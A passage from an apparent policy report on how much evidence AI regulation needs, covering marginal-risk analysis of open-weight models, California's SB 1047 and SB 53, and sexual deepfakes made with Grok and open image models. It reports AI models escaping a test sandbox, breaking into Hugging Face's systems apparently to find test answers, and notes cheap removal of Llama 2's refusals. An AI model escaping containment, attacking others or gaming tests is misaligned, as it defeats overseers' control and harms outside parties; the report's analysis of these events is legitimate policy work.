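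1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to governments.
2. **Existing risk.** The analyst asks how bad the problem is without open models. Attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, as well as "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
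3. **Existing defences.** Companies scan their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure doesn't expose everything.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a request to find a flaw looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.
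5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Defenders can use the same models. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain malicious code.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically favour attackers.

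Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. When they applied the same steps to sexual images made without the subject's consent, they found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence, so the method does not always favour open models.

Kapoor and colleagues also used it to assess seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The 2023 influenza hackathon was among the six, and evidence of marginal risk was one of the steps it lacked. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but that it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk. By the same reasoning, such a study can't rule out an increase.

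The fifth step is the hardest to reconcile with a demand for demonstrated harm, because it involves predicting how defences will improve. Such predictions often favour release, and anyone who accepts them can't consistently dismiss a forecast about attackers merely because it is a forecast. The sixth step partly addresses this problem by requiring analysts to state such assumptions where others can challenge them.

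Kapoor and colleagues said their framework was not a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't specify the baseline for comparison, which could be older technology, closed models or something else.

### Ten small increases

Officials who compare each new model only with the last can allow the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Ten releases that each raise the risk of some catastrophe by 10 percent multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A government that restricts any model raising the risk by at least 25 percent would restrict none of the ten if it compared each with its predecessor. If it instead measured from the risk before the first release, the third model would exceed the threshold, because 1.1³ is about 1.33.

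A moving baseline also makes the evidence almost impossible to collect. Suppose 6 percent of novices succeed at a dangerous task before the first of ten releases, and each release raises the success rate by a tenth. By the formula used earlier for the laboratory trial, detecting the first increase, from 6 to 6.6 percent, would take about 26,000 people in each group. Detecting the combined effect of all ten, from 6 to about 15.6 percent, would take only about 160 in each group. Someone who insists on a statistically significant result for each release will probably never see one, even though an affordable trial could detect the combined effect.

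Researchers had raised the problem before NTIA reported. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models, and recommends measuring increases in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Absolute measurement helps because if each release raises risk by 10 percent, the tenth adds about 2.4 times as much risk as the first. But a limit on the risk added by each release still allows small increases to accumulate.

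*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice a "slippery slope" for open weights in particular, because if the total risk turns out to be too high, a company can't withdraw them as it could a closed model. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* recommends setting a tolerable level of total risk before measuring marginal risk against it.

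The calculation assumes that nothing lowers the risk between releases. If better DNA screening or software security cut it by about 9 percent each time, the total risk would stay at its starting level. Finding out whether small increases add up to a large one therefore requires evidence beyond comparisons between one release and the next.

### The release of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI had looked for signs that people were misusing the smaller versions of GPT-2, but with gpt-oss its own researchers tried to misuse the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser,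 and on contests in which players break into practice systems.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two tests for release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model hadn't reached that level even with OpenAI's best training methods. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology evaluations.

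The gpt-oss case only partly illustrates the problem, because only the second test uses a moving baseline. The first test's limit doesn't shift with each competitor's release, but OpenAI chose that limit, and it was lenient. Wallace and colleagues reassured readers that the fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI rated below High, but o3 had already beaten most virology experts at troubleshooting.

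Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-oss might "marginally increase" the biological capabilities available in open models, and said that the results contributed to the decision to release it. After the release, the next developer could include gpt-oss among the existing models it compared a new one with. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this approach a "moving target" and object that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. They report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. The lack of comparable tests supports their complaint about missing standards, but the releases also support OpenAI's decision, because withholding gpt-oss would have kept such abilities from the public for only a few weeks.

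### When an equal model is already available

Developers have a serious argument for judging their models' risk relative to competitors' models. If anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding another one inconveniences honest users and barely affects an attacker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks made this kind of comparison, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to do so only if the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and said it would stay more protective than the rival and acknowledge the change publicly.

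The argument depends on the models being equal, which is hard to establish. A company may overestimate a rival's model or know little about its safeguards. Two models with slightly different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a popular second model adds to them even if it has no new abilities. These objections are weaker for a rare attack by a determined person who can already download an equally good model, and in that case the developers' argument is mostly right.

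It is right about one developer's choice, but a government chooses for many developers at once. An exchange under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests an example with three developers. Suppose each one's model independently has an 80 percent chance of leading to a disaster. If all three release, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 percent. A developer who alone holds back lowers it only to 96 percent, and can truthfully say that its restraint achieves little. If all three hold back, the chance falls to zero. But if one of them is in a country beyond the government's reach, a rule that stops the other two leaves the chance at 80 percent. The case for a restriction therefore depends heavily on how many capable developers it would bind, which became a central issue in the 2026 dispute over Kimi K3.

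NTIA recognised part of this problem, warning that its use of marginal risk did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems existed. But its third test counted only risk beyond that of models already in circulation, so the developer of such a model could readily argue that it added none.

### Fixing the baseline at a date

One remedy is to measure every model against the same point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models available. A review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. The paper recommends that developers state their choice and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable, but it does not require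 a fixed date.

A fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages. Even in 2025, the organisers of the laboratory trial couldn't entirely keep AI away from their internet-only group. By 2026 few people were working with the tools of 2023, so a comparison with them is increasingly artificial. Comparing a model with existing tools is easier, but in November 2026 Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still didn't do this systematically for open models. They also warned that a comparison made on release day can't establish how much harm a model will do, because other people may fine-tune it later.

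A government also can't decide individual releases using the fixed baseline alone. Suppose an eleventh model is no more dangerous than the tenth. It carries 2.6 times the original risk, but blocking it would achieve almost nothing, because the tenth is still available. A government needs the fixed baseline to tell whether the total risk has grown too large, and the moving baseline to tell whether blocking the next model would help. If the total is too high and blocking the model wouldn't help, the remaining options are defences outside the model, such as screening DNA orders.

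## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the law that followed

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. A member of Congress opposed it in a letter citing NTIA's advice, issued eight days earlier, that the federal government not restrict open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks and to report some incidents.

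### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to expensive modifications of them. Wiener (2024) explained in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that developers would have to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down the electric grid. If they found such an ability, they would have to take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. They would not need a licence or the state's approval before release.

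The bill would also have required developers to send safety plans to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the bill also required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener pointed out that the shutdown requirement no longer applied once a model left the developer's possession, so it didn't cover copies of published weights.

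SB 1047 was partly a restriction and partly a way to gather evidence. Its tests and audits would have helped show whether models were dangerous. Its duty to reduce any danger, backed by liability, could have stopped some releases.

### The evidence in 2024

The letter came from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee. She told Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" from advanced models in the form of mass casualties or weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought the bill largely ignored demonstrable risks such as discrimination and misinformation. A week later she and seven other California House members urged Newsom to veto it, warning of risks to the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit" (quoted in Government Technology).

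Lofgren's description of the evidence was fair at the time. In his reply, Wiener cited a biologist's prediction that models would soon be able to create new pathogens, and warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about their own products. These were expert judgements, and the RAND and OpenAI studies published that January had found no significant uplift.

But she drew more from the evidence than it could support. On whether the danger of open models justified the bill's precautions, she wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise," but her source, NTIA, had found too little evidence to conclude either way.

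Her argument about testing was stronger. Developers did not yet have a standard evaluation that could reliably show whether a model might cause the harms in the bill, so companies risked liability under unfinished guidance. Wiener replied that NIST, the federal standards agency, had just issued a draft, and that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never act. The lack of good tests is a real problem for companies that have to comply with a law, and also for anyone who demands evidence of danger, because unreliable tests can't provide it.

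Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not demand demonstrated harm. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, which sounds like a forecast based on measured trends, but he didn't say what it would have to show. His most specific complaint was that a threshold based on cost would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, which is a reason to target the law better rather than to wait. Wiener responded that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

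Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set a much higher bar in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He would keep to existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risks of AI compared with earlier computer systems. Existing law covers a good deal, since fraud and hacking are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses. But Casado defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. A model that doubled an attacker's chance of success would add marginal risk by the usual definition, but perhaps not by his, because the type of attack isn't new.

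Casado also calls AI "tremendously safe". He cites the mild consequences of GPT-2 and says that deepfakes had no meaningful effect on the 2024 presidential election. Even if he is right about both, neither case is much evidence about biological weapons. In the same month, Fortune (2024) quoted him admitting that a venture capitalist has a bias and should not drive the conversation, as he had done in the fight over SB 1047.

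*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) took a more moderate position five days before the veto. The 17 researchers wanted "highly committal policy" to rest on risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". But they expected much riskier models in the near future, and they supported testing, greater transparency and reports of misuse. They proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about which developments are likely could still agree on how to respond to them.

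They didn't define "highly committal". If it means hard to reverse, the same standard should apply to publishing the weights of a powerful model, since a legislature can at least repeal a law.

### Objections to design and cost

More evidence of danger would not have resolved many opponents' objections. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the bill fundamentally flawed because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. In a commentary quoted by CalChamber (2024), Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of Bommasani's co-authors, warned that the bill would penalise open-source developers, universities and small companies. The table separates the main objections.

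| Objection | Raised by | Would evidence of serious harm answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Little evidence of mass-casualty harm | Lofgren | Yes |
| No reliable tests for dangerous abilities | Lofgren | No, but better tests would |
| A cost threshold misses dangerous smaller models | Newsom | No, it would strengthen the case for a different threshold |
| The law should punish misuse, not regulate development | NetChoice | Only if it also showed that developers could prevent the harm |
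| Liability would discourage open releases | Lofgren, Li | No, but it could make the loss worth accepting |
| Companies would leave California or withhold models there | Lofgren | No, but it could make the loss worth accepting |

Only the objection in the top row is a demand for demonstrated harm. Someone could believe that advanced models are dangerous and still oppose SB 1047 for any of the other reasons.

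### Why evidence may be missing

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a government that requires too much before acting will neglect harms that are hard to measure, have no precedent, or are known only to companies. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it.

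Casper and colleagues give the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, as an example of an unprecedented failure. Nine successful flights rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a failure rate above about 28 percent per flight. They write that these successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings, so people had evidence of danger before the explosion.

They also describe a bias in who does the research. Technology companies fund or employ much of the field, and a review of 100 influential machine-learning papers found far more emphasis on performance than on ethics or users' rights.

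Casper and colleagues are right that the evidence is skewed, but it can overstate danger as well as understate it. Written biology tests, which are much easier to run than laboratory trials, suggested far larger gains for novices than the 2025 trial found.

Their remedy depends on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how developers do their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation immediately, because process rules produce the missing information.

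They propose 15 process objectives, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine and the United States had fully met one, which calls for a government AI safety institute. They argue that without such rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, since a lawyer could use the documents against them in court.

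They anticipate the objection that these rules would be burdensome, and answer that the largest developers had already promised to do much of this work. They also address the worry that disclosure would lead to stricter regulation, replying that it would do so only if the information persuaded policymakers.

The distinction is useful but harder to draw in practice, because an audit that must be finished before a company can release a model is also a temporary restriction. SB 1047 contained both types of rule. By Casper and colleagues' reasoning, a lack of evidence could at most have justified postponing the substantive rules, but the veto also stopped the tests and audits.

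### Testing the tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more proof to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change. They print three quotations that urge caution about acting on weak evidence, and invite readers to guess the sources. The quotations come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the House members' letter to Newsom.

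The similarity between the quotations shows only that people can abuse the argument. Someone could reasonably have asked for better evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous, and would have sounded the same.

The tobacco case also differs in what people knew. By 1965 researchers had documented that smoking kills, and the industry was disputing their findings. In 2024 nobody had documented mass deaths caused with the help of an AI model, so Lofgren was describing a real gap in the evidence. Ozone depletion is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it. But they based that prediction on chemistry that other scientists could check in a laboratory, and nobody has a comparably tested theory for predicting how much a model will help a terrorist.

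The comparison with fossil fuel companies is most useful as a warning about who holds the evidence. Those companies had internal forecasts of severe harm while they publicly cast doubt on climate change. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own products, which is a strong argument for requiring them to disclose it, but not for a ban.

Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's group for not disclosing five of the 17 authors' ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and several company founders. A later version of the article said that some affiliations were missing but didn't name them. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but the omission doesn't make the argument wrong. Supporters of regulation can also have backers with a stake in the outcome. Mission Local reports that Wiener's 2026 campaign for Congress benefited from hundreds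 of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

An essay in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, suggests that a better way to judge the sincerity of people who call for evidence is by whether they will name concrete findings that should trigger action. Bommasani and colleagues partly meet this test, since they asked for a blueprint but didn't supply its contents. Casado's essay names no such finding.

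### Agreement on disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, co-led by Li, to propose a framework for the most advanced models. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, drew on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research, a much broader range of evidence than observed harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* reports that experts cited the delays in regulating tobacco and social media as a lesson for the state.

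In July 2025 all 17 people who wrote the 2024 proposal, with three others, published an article in *Science* that moved closer to the position of Casper and colleagues. It acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and this time it listed many of the authors' commercial interests. It recommended more disclosure by developers, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that the lack of it doesn't paralyse governments. The two groups now largely agreed on process regulation but still hadn't settled how much evidence a substantive restriction needs.

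Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the California report's "trust, but verify" approach, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Under this approach, companies manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, and outsiders check their claims. The law took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them.

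SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet he signed a law with a similar limit. Casper and colleagues' argument can be used to defend this, since a crude threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, where a mistake usually leads to some unnecessary paperwork.

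Readers can compare the law with the 15 objectives using the official analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Objective | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Nothing |
| Model registration | Nothing |
| Basic information about each model | A public report on release |
| Internal risk assessments | Summaries from the largest developers |
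| Independent risk assessments | Disclosure of how far outsiders were involved |
| Plans to reduce risks | A published safety framework from the largest developers |
| Monitoring reports after release | Nothing |
| Security measures | A description in the framework |
| Computing resources | Nothing |
| Shutdown procedures | Nothing specific |
| Access to documents | Publication, with redactions |
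| Comparison of developers' documents in court | Nothing |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Nothing |
| Whistleblower protection | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |
| Incident reports | Reports to the state within 15 days, for a narrow set of incidents |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, which adopts the sceptics' argument about search engines. But the public source can't be another general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't dismiss a danger merely because a competitor's model already gives the same answers, which avoids part of the moving-baseline problem.

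### What SB 53 had produced by late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

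Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly committee. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The reporting rule could have provided earlier evidence, but because most of its categories require demonstrated harm, companies don't have to report most near misses.

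The state's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible for ordinary break-ins, but in this case the models had attacked another company without being told to. The public learned the details because OpenAI disclosed them and let outside researchers investigate, on the condition that they not examine how well its safeguards had worked.

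The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and it will be anonymised. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence officials already have. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

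The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating information for later policy. The law doesn't specify what should happen if that information is alarming, so it postpones the question of how much evidence would justify a restriction. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law doesn't bar developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. A company could report that its model greatly helps novices make a pathogen and still publish the weights without violating SB 53, if its own safety framework allowed it.

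The 2026 incidents changed some positions anyway. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a stronger law might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

By November his administration was recommending mandatory standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard, was one of the four expert advisers, so for her, at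 least, that call was not a pretext for permanent delay. The recommendations also include a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input, which no one has yet observed.

Wiener told Mission Local that the incidents had proved the bill's critics wrong. The incidents showed that models could escape their developers' control and attack an outside company, which many people had dismissed as science fiction, but they didn't show that models cause mass casualties, the harm Lofgren had said lacked evidence. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another House member who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna argued for federal regulation instead.

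Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but nobody can know whether the bill would have prevented it. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which an annual audit could easily have missed. An audit would still have let outsiders examine OpenAI's safety practices without needing the company's permission.

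## Sexual deepfakes: a harm that was documented before it was restricted

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos of real people naked or in sexual acts. By 2023 researchers had documented people using open image models for sexual abuse. This evidence met the demand for demonstrated harm, and binding rules followed in the United States in 2025 and the European Union in 2026. Opponents of SB 1047, by contrast, could say that nobody had yet seen the mass casualties the bill aimed to prevent.

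### From evidence to binding rules

In October 2022, Runway ML released Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator. Stability AI, Brooks's former employer, supplied computing power for its development. Eight months later, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023), in *Generative ML and CSAM*, reported that people were using open-source image models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The report came from the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. The Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation* warned that the production of these images, and of nonconsensual fake sexual images of adults, was growing and likely to get worse.

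Early counts of AI-generated child abuse material were small. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that in mid-2023, photorealistic AI images made up less than 1 percent of the abuse files in a sample of online communities devoted to child abuse. *Generative AI*, a study by a United Nations institute, counts 4,700 reports with verified AI-generated material among about 36 million US reports of online child exploitation that year. Even this small share meant thousands of reports, though a sceptic could have called it negligible.

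| Date | Event | Months since the 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Runway ML releases Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −8 |
| June 2023 | Stanford and Thorn report the abuse of open image models | 0 |
| May 2025 | The US Take It Down Act becomes law | 23 |
| December 2025 | Mass production of sexualised images with Grok begins | 30 |
| May 2026 | Deadline for US platforms to set up a removal process | 35 |
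| December 2026 | The EU ban on nudification tools starts to apply | 41 |

### The Grok surge

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users on X could ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person, and it posted the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December 2025, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. By the article's conservative estimate, at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women, or about 140 a minute.

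The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, made a broader estimate from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced over eleven days. It classified about 65 percent of the sample as sexualised, including 101 images of children. Extrapolating to all the images Grok produced in that period, the group estimated that about three million were sexualised, including more than 23,000 of children. With sampling error alone, the figure for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

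The definition is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the group's count included images of people in underwear or swimwear. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, which the count does not support. But even if only a tenth of them fit that description, Grok would have produced more than 2,000 such images in eleven days.

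Nobody appears to have counted the victims, and one person can appear in many images. MrDeepfakes, a fake sexual video forum that shut down in 2025, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 each. Those figures also show that women were being abused this way on a large scale before Grok made it front-page news.

X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said that Grok's account on X would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues point out that these limits didn't cover Grok's own app or website. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found such images were still on Grok in June.

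### What the two laws restrict

In the United States, Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", meaning a fake intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer couldn't distinguish from a real one. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The Act doesn't punish someone who makes a forgery and keeps it private, and it puts no limits on models or apps.

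Platforms must also remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. But Congress gave them a year to set up the process, so this duty was not yet in force when Grok's images flooded X. Although the harm was well documented, the law may still be poorly aimed. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) objects that the removal duty may reach a broader range of content than the crime does. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, which gives them a reason to delete images before checking them.

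The European ban, which negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026, four months after the Grok surge, restricts AI systems. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* connects the deal to the outrage over Grok. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A company may not put such a system on the market if its purpose is to make this material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material "without requiring significant technical modification". The ban on purpose-built tools covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. The rule on safeguards would probably have covered Grok as it worked in early January. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent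 of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The regulation leaves general-purpose open models largely alone. Developers may still build models that are technically able to produce nudity, and regulators must consider whether a model was released as open source when they judge whether its developer's response to misuse is adequate. In April AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that monitors automated systems, had warned that a ban could go too far for open-source AI, arguing that developers who take proper precautions shouldn't be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system. The final text addresses much of this concern.

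European law leaves regulators to decide what counts as "significant" modification. Outside developers removed the refusals from Llama 2, a language model, for about $200. If regulators treat equally cheap changes to an image model as significant, a developer could comply by adding safeguards that many users know how to remove. If regulators don't, some open image models may be impossible to offer lawfully in Europe.

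The European rule also doesn't require evidence that a particular system has hurt anyone. A tester can check whether the system produces the forbidden images, and the regulation allows for such testing with child abuse material where national law does. Demonstrated harm from earlier tools justified a rule for the whole category, so the rule covers a new nudification app even before that app has harmed anyone.

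### Why the evidence was persuasive

A sexual deepfake is itself evidence of harm, because anyone can look at the image and victims can recognise themselves in it. For biological weapons, researchers need a controlled trial to learn whether a model helps at all. There are also so many deepfake victims that the case for a rule never depended on one disputed incident. According to Euronews (2026), 99 percent of deepfake victims are women and girls.

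The cause was also unusually easy to establish. Grok made the images and posted them from its own account. Its output rose fourteenfold after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and fell when X restricted the feature. This wasn't a randomised trial, but it's hard to think of another explanation for the surge. Some users probably moved to Grok's app or to another tool, so the fall in public images overstates the fall in abuse.

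A sceptic could still question the marginal risk, meaning how much risk AI adds, since people were faking nude photographs long before it. The Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools had never matched Grok's ease of use or distribution. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, notes that current video generators can animate a single photo, so users no longer need to train a model on each target. Kapoor and colleagues had already found in 2024 that the marginal risk from sexual deepfakes was considerable.

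The banned function also has very little legitimate use. The regulation exempts medical uses and images the person has consented to, and there are few other good reasons to digitally undress someone. Even Brooks accepts limits on technology that has no plausible lawful use. In biology, legitimate and harmful uses are rarely this easy to separate.

The harm from wholly synthetic images of children was more contested, because some people argued that such images have no direct victim. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) replies that this overlooks other risks. According to Thorn, offenders train models on photographs of real abuse to make new images of the same children, and realistic fakes make it harder for investigators to find children who are still in danger.

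### Models that nobody can withdraw

X could change Grok within days because Grok runs on its company's servers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can't be changed this way because people can run it on their own computers. Thorn reported in November 2024, more than two years after the model's release, that models based on it were still the most popular way to make AI-generated abuse images in dark-web communities. Pfefferkorn, a research scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory, points out that people can easily keep making realistic explicit images on consumer hardware without any company's permission.

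The 4chan study found the same pattern in 2026. The Stable Diffusion family was the main source of nudified images. Wan, another openly released family, accounted for 61 percent of the videos of celebrities and 71 percent of the videos of other people. The laws deal with publication, apps and new systems partly because it is too late to withdraw these models.

There were ways to avoid this harm in 2022 other than banning open image models. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thorn considers the model a uniquely high risk, partly because of that material and partly because its training combined explicit images of adults with ordinary images of children. Its developers could have filtered the data before release without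 waiting for proof of misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) identifies open weights as a key driver of sexual deepfakes, but argues that safeguards could greatly reduce the harm without a ban on powerful open models.

The new ban has also had little visible effect so far. On 2 December 2026, the day it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. It is far too early to call the ban a failure, but Vergnolle reasonably asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of existing ones, such as the Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms.

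### The cost of waiting

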